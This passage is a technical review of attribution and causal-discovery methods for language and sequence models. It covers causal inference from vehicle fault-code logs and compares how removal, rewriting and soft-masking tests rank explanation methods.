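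One test of CAGE added filler sentences to mathematics problems and checked whether the original sentences received the credit. An original sentence counted as covered if its share of the credit was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal split among the originals. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, and the average improvement across all 20 was 40%. However, this measure is easy to satisfy. In the paper's printed example, every second sentence is filler, so giving every sentence the same score, filler included, would put each original at or above the 0.5 threshold and achieve perfect coverage. Chaining tends to spread scores more evenly, which could explain part of the gain.

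The deletion tests are more convincing. Walker and Ewetz overwrote prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how fast the probability of the output fell. They compared the plain and chained scores of five attribution methods on up to four models and three datasets. CAGE's chained scores did better in all 80 comparisons, by an average of 16% on the mathematics problems and 11% on the other two datasets. Both versions in each comparison used the same direct scores and the same deletion test, so the gain comes from including the paths through the model's own text.

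## When does influence on the model reveal a cause in the data?

A perturbation score shows what a model's prediction depends on, but a mechanic wants to know what caused a car's fault. In four papers, a team from BMW and the University of Augsburg tries to use the model to find that cause. The team treats the model as a density estimator, which approximates the probabilities of real sequences, and counts a CMI above some threshold as a causal link.

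OSCAR and CARGO (2025) look for the causes of failures, and TRACE (2026) looks for links between codes. Math then combined both tasks in SEQ2CAUSE, which also looks for links between codes across a whole fleet.

### Markov boundaries

OSCAR and CARGO look for the Markov boundary of each failure, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others uninformative about it. In general, a variable's Markov boundary contains its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. These other causes are included because they can be informative about the variable once the effects are known. For example, a car might not start because of a flat battery or an empty tank, so if it won't start, finding a full tank makes a flat battery more likely.

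Math and colleagues assume that failures come at the end of the log and don't cause any events in it, so a failure's boundary contains only its direct causes. Suppose an ignition fault causes misfires, and the misfires damage the catalytic converter. The boundary of the converter failure then contains the misfire code but not the ignition code, because the ignition code adds no information once the misfires are known.

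### From information to cause

A positive CMI shows only that an event helps to predict the target. To call the event a cause, Math and Lienhart make four main assumptions, which SEQ2CAUSE keeps:

- Temporal precedence: causes come before their effects in the log.
- Causal sufficiency: the log records everything relevant, so no hidden factor influences two of its events.
- A good model: at every position, the KL divergence between the true next-event distribution and the model's is at most a small number ε.
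- Strong faithfulness: every real causal link has a CMI well above the noise that the model's errors can create.

If an event carries information about a later target, then the event influences the target, the target influences the event, or something else influences both. The target cannot influence the event because it comes later. We assume any common cause is in the log, so conditioning on the whole past removes its effect. If the event still carries information about the target after this conditioning, it must influence the target.

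Each assumption can fail in an ordinary car. A control unit that checks a sensor once a minute may log a fault after the codes that the fault triggered, and the method would then infer the link in the wrong direction. Faithfulness fails when two effects cancel. For example, cold weather turns on a good heating system, so the indoor temperature stays the same and seems unaffected by the weather.

OSCAR and CARGO required a perfect model, and Math and Lienhart wrote that it was difficult to give a guarantee for an imperfect one. TRACE gave such a guarantee, and SEQ2CAUSE refined it.

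### The error bound

The bound limits how far the estimated CMI can be from the true one, given enough sampled histories:

|estimated CMI − true CMI| ≤ 2Φ(√(ε_T / 2))

Φ(δ) = δ ln 2 + (1 + δ) · h(δ / (1 + δ))

Here h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. ε_T is the part of the model's error that concerns the target, meaning the KL divergence between the target's true probability and the predicted one. The proof has four steps:

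1. Pinsker's inequality turns the KL divergence into a difference in probability. The model's probability for the target is off by at most δ = √(ε_T / 2).
2. A known result about entropy, the Alicki–Fannes–Winter inequality, shows that when two distributions over a yes-or-no target differ by at most δ, their conditional entropies differ by at most Φ(δ).
3. CMI is a difference between two conditional entropies, each off by at most Φ(δ), so its error is at most 2Φ(δ).
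4. With more histories, the estimate approaches the model's own CMI, so only the model's error remains.

The method should therefore accept a link when its estimated CMI is above 2Φ, because the true CMI is zero when there is no link, and the estimate then can't exceed 2Φ. A real link is guaranteed to pass this threshold only if its true CMI is above 4Φ. Strong faithfulness is the assumption that every real link has a true CMI above 4Φ.

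### Checking the bound on its own example

Math illustrates the bound with 1,000 event types, an excess loss ε of 0.05 nats and a target that occurs one time in 1,000. It takes ε_T to be about ε times the target's frequency, or 0.00005. Then δ is 0.005, Φ(δ) is 0.035 and the noise floor 2Φ is 0.070 nats. The paper gives the floor as 0.053 and twice the floor as about 0.01, but the correct figures are 0.070 and 0.140.

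The example's arithmetic slips matter less than its failure to compare the required CMI of 0.140 nats with the entropy of the target, which CMI can't exceed. An event with a frequency of 0.001 has an entropy of only 0.0079 nats. Even an earlier event that completely determined the target would fall short of the requirement by a factor of about 18, so no link to such a target can satisfy strong faithfulness.

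More frequent targets don't satisfy it either:

| Target frequency | Noise floor (nats) | CMI required of a real link (nats) | Highest possible CMI (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.325 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.056 |
| 0.001 | 0.070 | 0.140 | 0.0079 |

As targets become rarer, the floor falls, but the highest possible CMI falls faster, so the condition is harder to meet. For the target with frequency 0.001, it can be met only if ε is below about 0.00007 nats, roughly 1/670 of its value in the example. This counts against Math's conclusion, drawn from the falling floor, that large vocabularies make each test more sensitive.

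Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that ε_T shrinks with the target's frequency, and Math proves only that ε_T is at most ε. A model can concentrate its error on one event. If it gives one code a probability of just over 5% instead of 0.1% and keeps the other codes in their correct proportions, its excess loss is 0.05 nats, all of it from that code's probability. In that case ε_T equals ε, and the bound allows an error of 1.14 nats. CMI for a yes-or-no target is at most 0.693 nats, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible value.

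The main experiment on artificial data used a threshold of 0.00003 nats for accepting links, more than 2,000 times lower than the 0.070 floor. At 0.070, the theorem would protect against false links, but the method would also miss every real link to a rare event. At 0.00003, the theorem guarantees neither that the accepted links are real nor that the rejected ones are absent. It does establish that the errors disappear as the model approaches the true process, provided the other assumptions hold, but this doesn't certify any model in the experiments.

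Math and Lienhart acknowledge part of this gap. They found that a threshold of about 0.000014 nats gave the best F1 for TRACE, which they describe as orders of magnitude below the worst-case bound. They conclude that the typical error must be much smaller than the worst case, which is plausible given the results. But they found this threshold by comparing the output with known links, which an analyst with real logs doesn't have. Using vocabularies of 100 to 2,000 event types, they also fitted a rule that puts the best threshold near 0.017 divided by the number of types. The rule would give about 0.0000006 nats for 29,100 fault codes, but that vocabulary is far larger than any they used to fit it.

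### Can anyone measure ε?

The excess loss is the model's average loss minus the entropy of the true process, which is the lowest average loss any model could reach. Researchers can calculate that entropy for artificial data. For real logs, Math suggests using the lowest validation loss seen as training converges. But if a model stops improving before it reaches the entropy, for example because it has too little data, this method would make its excess loss seem close to zero. The fault-code model has a loss of 1.91 nats, and nobody knows how much of that is unavoidable.

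The loss is also an average over real sequences, but the theorem requires a small error at every position. TRACE and SEQ2CAUSE query the model on logs with random events in the middle, and a low loss on real logs does not limit the error on these altered logs.

In practice, the method seems to tolerate moderate errors in the model. As Math and Lienhart made the model worse, TRACE began to miss links but seldom added false ones, and precision (the share of accepted links that are real) stayed near 0.95. They place the limit of tolerable error at about 0.1. Their graph plots a normalised score, which divides the excess loss by the gap between a random guesser and a perfect model. In the main artificial benchmark that gap is about 4.5 nats, so a score of 0.1 would mean an excess loss of 0.45 nats. Math advises practitioners to distrust any result with ε above 0.1, but the paper uses ε for both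 the raw and the normalised quantity, so the limit on this benchmark could be either 0.1 or about 0.45 nats.

### Results on artificial sequences

For the main test, the researchers trained a model with the LLaMA architecture on sequences of 64 events, with 1,000 possible event types. They then compared the links they inferred from it in single sequences with the true links. They counted a link as true if randomising the earlier event shifted the later event's distribution by more than 0.05 nats of KL divergence, averaged over ten replacements.

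| Method | F1 (%) | Precision (%) | Wrong or missing links |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEQ2CAUSE | 91.3 | 89.7 | 28.6 |
| Probability difference, same model | 69.2 | 71.6 | 100.2 |
| Saliency (input × gradient) | 67.3 | 51.4 | 160.2 |
| Shapley value sampling | 60.0 | 55.5 | 148.0 |
| Attention weights from BERT | 50 | 35.0 | 321.0 |

SEQ2CAUSE's lead is large, and guessing at random gave an F1 of only 1%. But the definition of a true link favours SEQ2CAUSE, because both involve randomising events, measuring a KL divergence and applying a threshold. The other methods had to match a standard they weren't designed for. The test still isn't circular, assuming that the researchers randomised events in the generator, because a trained model has to reproduce the generator's responses.

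The generator also has no hidden variables. Each event depends only on earlier events, so causal sufficiency, the most doubtful assumption, holds by design. The test shows that the method can find causes when that assumption is true.

TRACE and SEQ2CAUSE report identical averages and standard deviations for the methods in the table, but they describe different data generators, and only the one in SEQ2CAUSE lets past events interact. Different generators would almost certainly not give the same figures, so the results are weak evidence that the method works when past events interact.

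The threshold matters too. A separate test, with vocabularies of up to 8,000 event types, used a threshold of 0.0001 instead of 0.00003 and 64 histories instead of 128. F1 stayed near 81% at every vocabulary size. For 1,000 types, that is ten points below the main result, though the model was about as good.

### Adding up evidence from many sequences

To find links that hold across a whole data set, SEQ2CAUSE uses the minimum description length principle, which accepts a more complex explanation only if it shortens the description of the data by more than its own length. Describing a link from code u to code v takes a fixed number of nats, about 13.8 for 1,000 event types. Each time v follows u, the method adds the log of the ratio of v's probability with u known to its probability without u known. It accepts the link if the total exceeds the number of nats needed to describe it.

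A fixed cost causes trouble when the model has a small bias. If the bias adds 0.001 nats to each occurrence of a pair, a false link will pass after about 13,800 occurrences. Math therefore raises the threshold by an allowance for the model's error, which grows with the number of occurrences. With 50,000 artificial sequences, the allowance made the difference between a useless result and a good one:

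| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEQ2CAUSE with the allowance | 81.5 | 54.6 | 65.4 |
| SEQ2CAUSE without it | 4.2 | 99.7 | 8.0 |
| TF-IDF | 17.4 | 89.6 | 29.1 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 5.6 | 91.6 | 10.5 |

Recall is the share of real links that a method finds. The last two methods count how often events occur near each other, and both accept far too many links. They performed worse than SEQ2CAUSE even when Math chose their thresholds using the right answers. Here the error analysis guides the choice of threshold, whereas in single sequences the researchers set it by hand.

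### Results on vehicle logs

The researchers tried to recover the codes behind 474 kinds of failure from 50,000 logs of real cars, with 29,100 code types. The scores weight each kind of failure by how common it is, so the F1 scores can't be calculated exactly from the precision and recall beside them.

| Method | Evidence | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | Single log | 55.3 | 31.4 | 40.0 |
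| SEQ2CAUSE | Single log | 58.2 | 35.5 | 46.1 |
| CARGO | All logs | 60.6 | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| SEQ2CAUSE | All logs | 68.6 | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| TF-IDF | All logs | 41.3 | 18.7 | 25.8 |

CARGO combines logs by voting. It keeps a code as a cause if OSCAR's procedure flags it in a large enough share of the logs. The required share falls from 50% for rare failures towards 5% for common ones, because a code can reach a high share by chance when there are only a few logs.

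OSCAR and CARGO have a practical advantage in speed. They took about 12 minutes, while older algorithms for finding Markov boundaries didn't finish within three days. Math also tested the older algorithms on an easier task, with the 500 most common codes and 500 logs. They finished but scored zero, against 58.4% for SEQ2CAUSE. That comparison is less fair, because SEQ2CAUSE used a model already trained on a far larger set of logs.

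The meaning of these scores depends on what counts as a correct answer. Math and colleagues took the correct causes from Boolean rules that engineers wrote to define each failure. In their example, a failure is present if the log contains code 1, code 3, either code 5 or 8, and either code 12 or 18, and lacks at least one of codes 10 and 20. These codes define the failure rather than causing it the way a weak battery causes low voltage. The test therefore measures how well a method recovers a hidden rule from examples, which is difficult and useful to engineers who maintain such rules, but it reveals little about what goes wrong inside a car. It also can't expose a cause outside the log, because the log contains everything that determines the label.

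The rules make the task harder in some ways. A code that must be absent won't be in the log, so it can't be scored, which may lower recall. Engineers also change the rules over time, and about 12% are missing. The example rule also contradicts an assumption shared by OSCAR and CARGO that a code's influence on a failure ends when the next code appears. If a failure requires both code 1 and code 3, code 1 still matters after many other codes. Math no longer lists this assumption for SEQ2CAUSE.

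OSCAR did poorly on rare failures, where Math and colleagues suspect that the model's probabilities are unreliable. When scoring started after 20 codes, a larger model trained on more data raised the F1 for causes from 29.0% to 36.5%. But moving the starting point from 15 codes to 30 lowered the F1 for causes from 40.0% to 26.6%, even though the failure model's F1 rose from 90.6% to 92.6%. The later start also replaces more of the log with sampled codes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better prediction. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with Math's claim that every improvement in prediction tightens the causal guarantees "for free".

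The papers give an example graph of links between codes in real logs, but no set of correct answers to compare it with. SEQ2CAUSE uses these links to select a root cause, defined as the earliest event that leads to the failure's Markov boundary. A single false link from an early code can change that result. Math and Lienhart rightly advise experts to treat the graphs as hypotheses to check.

### Granger causality

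Granger methods, which test whether one event helps to predict another, date from the economist Clive Granger's work in 1969. His basic definition uses only the past of the two series, so ice cream sales could count as a cause of drownings if people buy ice cream on the first warm days and start swimming a week later.

Math argues that SEQ2CAUSE goes beyond Granger causality because it needs no linear model, randomises the events in between and conditions on the full history. The first difference applies only to Granger's original test, since later versions use neural networks. Randomising the events in between can't reveal a common cause that is missing from the log. Conditioning on the full history removes common causes only if the log contains them all. The causal conclusion depends on that assumption, and under it a Granger test that uses the full history could also support a causal claim.

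Math also cites the gap of more than 20 points between SEQ2CAUSE and the probability-difference score (which the paper calls Neural Granger) as evidence that intervention helps. But the gap can't be due to randomising if both scores used the same randomised events, and if they didn't, the comparison changed both the score and the events.

A simpler explanation is that KL divergence is better at detecting changes in the probabilities of rare events. When an event's probability rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, the difference is one percentage point and the divergence is 0.016 nats. When it rises from 50% to 51%, the difference is the same but the divergence is 0.0002 nats. With 1,000 event types, most probabilities are small, so a score that responds to relative changes has an advantage unrelated to causation.

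### The weak battery

Suppose one car in ten has a weak battery, which the log doesn't record. In these cars, a low-voltage code and a later sensor code each appear with probability 0.9, independently of each other. In other cars, each appears with probability 0.01. The low-voltage code has no effect on the sensor.

A perfect model will give the sensor code a probability of 0.82 after a low-voltage code and 0.02 without one. The CMI is 0.188 nats, more than 6,000 times the threshold in the artificial test, so SEQ2CAUSE would report a strong causal link. But if a software update stopped the car from logging low voltage, the sensor code would be just as common as before.

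More data can't fix this, because the model already predicts the logs correctly. Combining results from many cars doesn't help either, since voting removes errors that vary from log to log and this one recurs across the fleet. If the log recorded the state of the battery, conditioning on that state would bring the CMI to zero. Math and colleagues suggest that with so many kinds of code, the log may capture more of the potential common causes, though they add that this reduces the risk without eliminating it.

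Both later papers include a test under the heading of hidden confounding, the usual term for this problem. In one part, the researchers replaced events in the history with random ones. TRACE missed more links, but its precision stayed above 0.8 even with 40% of the history corrupted. In the other, they deleted events at random, and the method continued to perform well as long as fewer than 20% were missing.

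Neither part simulates a hidden common cause. Random noise doesn't create a dependence between two events, so it gives the method no false link to find. Random deletion mostly removes events that lie between a cause and its effect. The researchers also seem to have altered only the sequences they analysed, not the ones the model learned from. A weak battery would be missing from the training data too, which is why the model learns to treat one code as a sign of the other. A proper test would pick an event type that triggers two others, remove it from all the data, train a new model and count how often the method links the other two.

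### Gradients and time series

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, make a similar argument for measurements that vary continuously, such as temperatures or prices. Instead of replacing a past value, they ask how much the prediction changes when the value changes slightly. For variable j, ℓ steps before the target, the score is:

H = E[(∂ log p(target | past) / ∂x_j)²]

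They prove that j at that lag is a direct cause exactly when H is above zero, assuming that nothing acts instantaneously, the window of past values is long enough and the data are faithful to the causal graph. H covers the target's whole distribution, while Granger's original test covers only the average, so H would also detect a variable that makes the target more volatile without changing its average.

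The practical method is less general. Wang and colleagues trained their transformers on squared error, so the models predict only an average, and the method would probably miss a variable that affects only volatility. They replaced the gradient with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit for an output backwards through the network. To turn the scores into a graph, they kept either the k highest-scoring inputs for each target or every input with more than an equal share of the credit. Unless all the scores are equal, both rules select causes even when the series is pure noise. The method matched or outperformed established methods, including Granger tests, on simulated data.

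Wang and colleagues allow hidden variables, provided they don't create a false dependence between the target and something that isn't its cause. This assumption is more permissive than assuming that nothing is hidden, but it excludes the case of the weak battery. When the assumption fails, they suggest using the graph as a starting point for an algorithm designed for hidden variables. They also note that any model that fits the conditional distribution would work, so the theorem doesn't depend on the transformer, despite the paper's title.

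Gradients are hard to apply to fault codes because there is no small step from one code to another. Resampling suits such data better, but both approaches need the same kind of assumption to infer causes from predictions.

### Text written by people and text written by models

Math's claim that every frontier next-token model is already "a causal discovery engine" is doubtful for text that people wrote. A language model trained on news reports will learn that "thunder" makes "rain" more likely a few words later, but the common cause is a storm that the reporter saw, which isn't in the text. Almost everything that leads a person to write one word after another is hidden in this way, so a high CMI between two words means that the first helps predict the second, but doesn't explain why the reporter wrote either.

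Influence on the model does reveal a cause in the data when the model wrote the text itself. Each token of a chatbot's answer is drawn at random from a distribution that the model computed from the context. Two words in the user's prompt may well share a hidden cause in the user's mind, but the user's thoughts can affect the answer only through the prompt. Replacing a word and running the model again is therefore an experiment on the process that produced the answer. The analyst only has to include the sampling rules in that process. If the chatbot used top-p sampling, for example, its answer was drawn from the probabilities after truncation.

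## How do the methods compare in tests?

Nobody knows the correct attribution scores for a real language model, so researchers usually check whether the units that a method ranks highest matter to the prediction. They remove units from the prompt one at a time, starting with the highest score, and plot how fast the prediction falls, with a steep early drop indicating a good method.

### Removal curves

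Take the prompt that states a fact twice, and add a third sentence that helps a little. As long as one copy of the fact remains, the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 with the third sentence and 0.85 without it. If both copies are gone, the probability is 0.1. Occlusion gives the third sentence a score of 0.05 and each copy zero. SHAP gives the third sentence 0.03 and each copy 0.38. The two methods therefore remove the sentences in different orders:

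| Sentences removed | Probability, occlusion's order | Probability, SHAP's order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Researchers summarise such curves in several ways. AOPC (area over the perturbation curve) is the average drop over all steps. It is 0.30 for occlusion and 0.53 for SHAP. Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing a fixed number of top units. With two units removed, it is 0.05 for occlusion and 0.80 for SHAP. Sufficiency is the drop when only the top units remain, so lower is better. With one unit kept, it is 0.80 for occlusion, which keeps the minor sentence, and 0.05 for SHAP.

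*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compared methods on 100 examples with a model of 0.8 billion parameters. LIME, KernelSHAP and a SHAP variant all did better than leave-one-out on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves. This is expected because they remove many units at once, as the later steps of these tests do.

Occlusion leads at the first step in the example because it always finds the best single unit to remove, provided that the test removes units the same way and measures the same output. If the test instead replaces units with sampled alternatives, methods that resample one unit at a time have this advantage. Pham and colleagues found that deletion and input marginalization each did best on the test that altered the text the same way it did.

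The choice of output has a similar effect. The SHAP variant in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* explains log-odds, while the ordinary KernelSHAP it was compared with explains probabilities. Across four models, the variant did significantly better when the test measured log-odds (p = 0.004), but the two methods did not differ significantly when the test measured probabilities (p = 0.606).

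### How often removal produces unusual text

Removal is a particular problem for autoregressive models, which learn from complete text and rarely see gaps or filler tokens. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) measured how often removal pushes a prompt out of distribution for two versions of Gemma-2b, a small Google model. They fine-tuned one to classify texts and used the other as released, already tuned to follow instructions.

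For each version, they computed the log-probabilities of 200 ordinary sentences from film reviews. They then altered between 10% and 50% of the tokens in each sentence, choosing those that an attribution method had ranked highest. An altered sentence counted as off-distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the ordinary ones, so about 1% is the rate to expect from normal text. These are the percentages for the instruction-tuned model:

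| Treatment of the top tokens | Chosen by gradient norm | Chosen by erasure | Chosen by KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by Pythia 1.4B | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Rewritten by Pythia 2.8B | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Rewritten by GPT-J | 8.3 | 10.9 | 6.4 |
| Deleted | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Hidden from attention | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| Replaced with a mask token | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Replaced with an unknown-word token | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |

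The deletion row is the most worrying, because deleting tokens chosen by KernelSHAP made the text unusual four times as often as deleting tokens chosen by gradient norm. A removal test therefore favors some methods over others, since a method can score well by choosing tokens whose removal garbles the sentence.

Almost no inputs counted as off-distribution for the fine-tuned model, even when mask tokens replaced the top tokens. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh interpret this as evidence that fine-tuned models tolerate damaged text. But a sentence with half its words masked is clearly unusual, so the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities are probably no longer a reliable way to detect unusual text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that fine-tuning reduces the general knowledge of language that such detection needs.

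### Editing the important tokens

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh propose rewriting the top-ranked tokens fluently so that the model changes its answer. The fewer tokens a rewrite needs, the better the attribution method has found the ones that matter. They first trained three editors, the models in the table's first three rows, to fill masked gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. The test then works as follows:

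1. The model under study classifies a text, for example as positive.
2. An attribution method scores each token by how much it favours that label over the runner-up.
3. The test masks the top 10% of tokens and gives the editor the masked text with the runner-up label, here negative.
4. The editor fills the gaps, and the model classifies the new text.
5. If the label hasn't changed, the test masks another 10% and tries again, up to 50%.

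The score is the average percentage of tokens masked when the test stops, so lower is better. A text whose label never changes counts as 50%. The following figures are averages over the three editors, with 200 texts per data set:

| Method | Short reviews, fine-tuned | Long reviews, fine-tuned | Short reviews, instruction-tuned | Long reviews, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 30.6 | 41.2 | 42.8 |
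| Erasure | 35.2 | 33.3 | 41.1 | 43.2 |
| Gradient × input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.7 | 43.5 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 43.7 | 43.5 |
| Random order | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.6 | 45.8 |

Erasure is a form of occlusion that sets a token's vector to zero. On the fine-tuned model, erasure and gradient norm were clearly better than a random order, while KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients were not. On the instruction-tuned model, the gaps were smaller and different methods did best. No method consistently beat a random order for the instruction-tuned model on a third data set, which contained news articles sorted by topic.

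KernelSHAP's poor result may come partly from the way the test used it. The correct contrast is each token's score for the chosen label minus its score for the runner-up. For KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, the researchers rescaled both labels' scores to the same vector length before subtracting. If one token raises the chosen label's score by 3 and the runner-up's by 1, and no other token matters, the correct contrast is 2. After rescaling, both scores are 1 and the contrast is zero. The researchers did not rescale the other methods' scores, and only KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did no better than random on the fine-tuned model.

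For the instruction-tuned model, the ranking of the methods also depended on how the test altered the text. The rankings from the three editors agreed closely, but correlations involving deletion, filler tokens or hidden tokens were low. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute this to off-distribution text, which fits their measurements. For the fine-tuned model, the methods ranked similarly under deletion, filler tokens, hidden tokens and rewriting.

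Agreement among the editors doesn't prove that their ranking is correct, since they all learned the same task from similar examples. An editor can also replace a neutral word with a decisive one. If it is allowed to rewrite "a" in "a film about sailors", it can write "no" or "another dull", even though the original "a" had no influence on the label. A method can therefore score well partly by finding good places to insert an opinion. The test is still an improvement for off-the-shelf models, because the older treatments often produce text to which the model assigns a very low probability.

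### The same explanation under two tests

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much the verdict on an explanation depends on the test. Their method keeps the top 20% of tokens and either deletes the rest or replaces them with words from other texts. It then computes how much of the prediction survives:

retention = [f(kept tokens) − f(empty text)] / [f(full text) − f(empty text)]

The test does the same for 50 random sets of tokens of equal size. The explanation's win rate is the share of these sets that it beats, so 50% is no better than chance. In one example, a classifier gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, and the explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". When the test deletes the other words, the retention is 0.79 and the win rate is 92%. When it replaces them instead, the retention falls to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%.

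They tested attention and gradient scores on seven language models and four English data sets. For attention, switching between deletion and replacement moved 5 of 28 results across the 55% threshold they use for positive evidence. The largest change came when Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another. Attention's win rate was 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under replacement, while gradients stayed between 83% and 84%. A researcher who used only one of the tests would therefore have preferred attention under deletion but strongly preferred gradients under replacement.

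Comparison with random sets also shows that a large drop can mean very little. Under deletion, 18 of 56 explanations were worse than random, although several were only a few points below 50%. Basu and Chakraborty also scored reasoning steps by comprehensiveness, counting a drop above 0.5 as positive, and compared the results with the win rate. The two measures disagreed in 53 of 120 cases. In 49 of those, only comprehensiveness was positive, because removing almost anything damaged the output.

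Their replacement test turns the example into "gorgeous a seductive an", which is no more fluent than the version produced by deletion. The two tests disagree, and the results don't show which is closer to the model's behaviour on ordinary text.

### MExGen: summaries and answers

Most of these tests use classification, but *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (ACL 2025) adapts LIME and SHAP to summarisation and question answering. Its method, MExGen, scores whole sentences first, then splits the important ones into phrases or words and scores those. This keeps the number of units manageable in a long article.

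MExGen can use several scoring methods. C-LIME fits a linear model, as LIME does, but changes only a few units at a time so that the altered prompts stay close to the original. L-SHAP computes Shapley-style averages using only the units near the one it scores. The researchers compared both with leave-one-out and with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's standard method for text, which gives every token in a cluster the same score.

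In the preprint's main test, they changed up to 20% of the input tokens in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change. Higher is better:

| Data and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM news summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
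| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

L-SHAP ties with C-LIME in the first row and beats it in the third, although the preprint describes C-LIME as consistently better than the other methods. Leave-one-out does surprisingly well except with Flan-UL2, which returned only text. A score based on the wording of one new summary is probably noisy, and C-LIME and L-SHAP reduce that noise by combining many altered prompts.

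PartitionSHAP also divides the text differently, so its results don't isolate the effect of the scoring rule. A comparison with Captum's LIME used the same units, and C-LIME was better, but the researchers could run it on only one model and data set. All three models use an encoder that processes the prompt in both directions, so the results may not transfer to the decoder-only models behind most chatbots.

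The choice of similarity measure for text outputs also affected the results. In a given test, the explanation that used the same measure as the test usually did best. Log-probability did well on all the tests the researchers tried, so they recommend it where the model supplies it.

They also asked 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company to compare explanations for ten news summaries. Participants thought that C-LIME explained the model better than L-SHAP did. They also preferred explanations based on BERTScore, which measures the similarity of two texts, over those based on log-probability. The automatic tests hadn't shown this difference. Participants had no significant preference between scores for whole sentences and scores for smaller parts of the text.

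Such ratings show what people find convincing, since participants can't see what the model used. On three language models, Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between an explanation's win rate and its overlap with words that people had marked as important.

The published abstract adds that MExGen gives more faithful explanations than language models do when asked to explain themselves.

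### HETA and its benchmark

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, from the ICLR 2026 conference, reports much larger gains. HETA scores token i with a product:

score = M · (β · S + γ · I)

M is the token's share of the attention that reaches the target position, weighted by the size of the vectors that attention passes on. S measures the curvature, or how fast the gradient changes as the token's vector changes. I is the KL divergence between the predictions with and without a mask over the token. The researchers set β and γ to 0.5.

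They say that the curvature term captures interactions between tokens, but the formula in the main text changes one token's vector and uses only the gradient for that same token, so it leaves out the mixed derivatives that measure interactions. In the function x₁ · x₂, for example, each input's effect depends on the other, but the second derivative with respect to x₁ alone is zero. A definition in the appendix includes the mixed derivatives, so it isn't clear which version the experiments used.

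The benchmark has 2,000 items. Each joins a passage from a story to a science passage and a question that only the science passage answers. In one example, a woman returns to her village after a storm, the next sentence explains that photosynthesis occurs mainly in leaves, and the question asks where photosynthesis takes place. A good method should score the words about leaves and ignore the village. The measure, called Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA), is:

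DSA = share of the score on the relevant science words − share on the story

DSA can't exceed 1, because the scores for both passages together sum to one. Yet *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* reports 5.10 for HETA and 3.78 for ReAGent on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which the published formula can't produce. The abstract claims better agreement with human annotations, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the relevant words. The two models agreed closely, but this is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since both come from OpenAI and may share biases.

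The other main test is the soft one that Zhao and Shan used for ReAGent. It blanks out random parts of each token's vector in proportion to the token's score. On the city task with GPT-J, HETA scored 10.3, the next-best method 2.05, and ReAGent 1.68, although the text describes ReAGent as consistently second. In Zhao and Shan's test of six models, ReAGent had reached 5.40 on this task.

The main tables contain no results for occlusion, LIME or SHAP. The closest substitutes are ContextCite, a relative of LIME, and a version of HETA that keeps only the masking term, which amounts to occlusion scored by KL divergence. On GPT-J, that version averaged 2.23 over three tasks, while the best competing method in the main table averaged 1.74, so ordinary occlusion might have finished second. The same comparison lists full HETA at 9.78, but its three scores in the main table average 7.8. With this many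 inconsistencies, HETA's lead isn't good evidence until someone else reproduces it.

### Noiser and a different judge

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues did include occlusion, LIME and a gradient version of SHAP in their tests of Noiser, which adds noise to token vectors. They used the soft test too. A score of zero means no better than random:

| Task | Noiser | Occlusion | LIME | Gradient SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
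| Completing a known fact | 1.81 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Naming a city or related word | 5.07 | 3.01 | 0.48 | 1.95 |
| Continuing a biography | 5.58 | 3.67 | 1.54 | 1.52 |

Occlusion ranks second on the last two tasks. On the city task, however, eight of the ten methods have scores that are identical to four decimal places for two Gemma models of different sizes. This looks like a copying error, so the averages for that task are unreliable.

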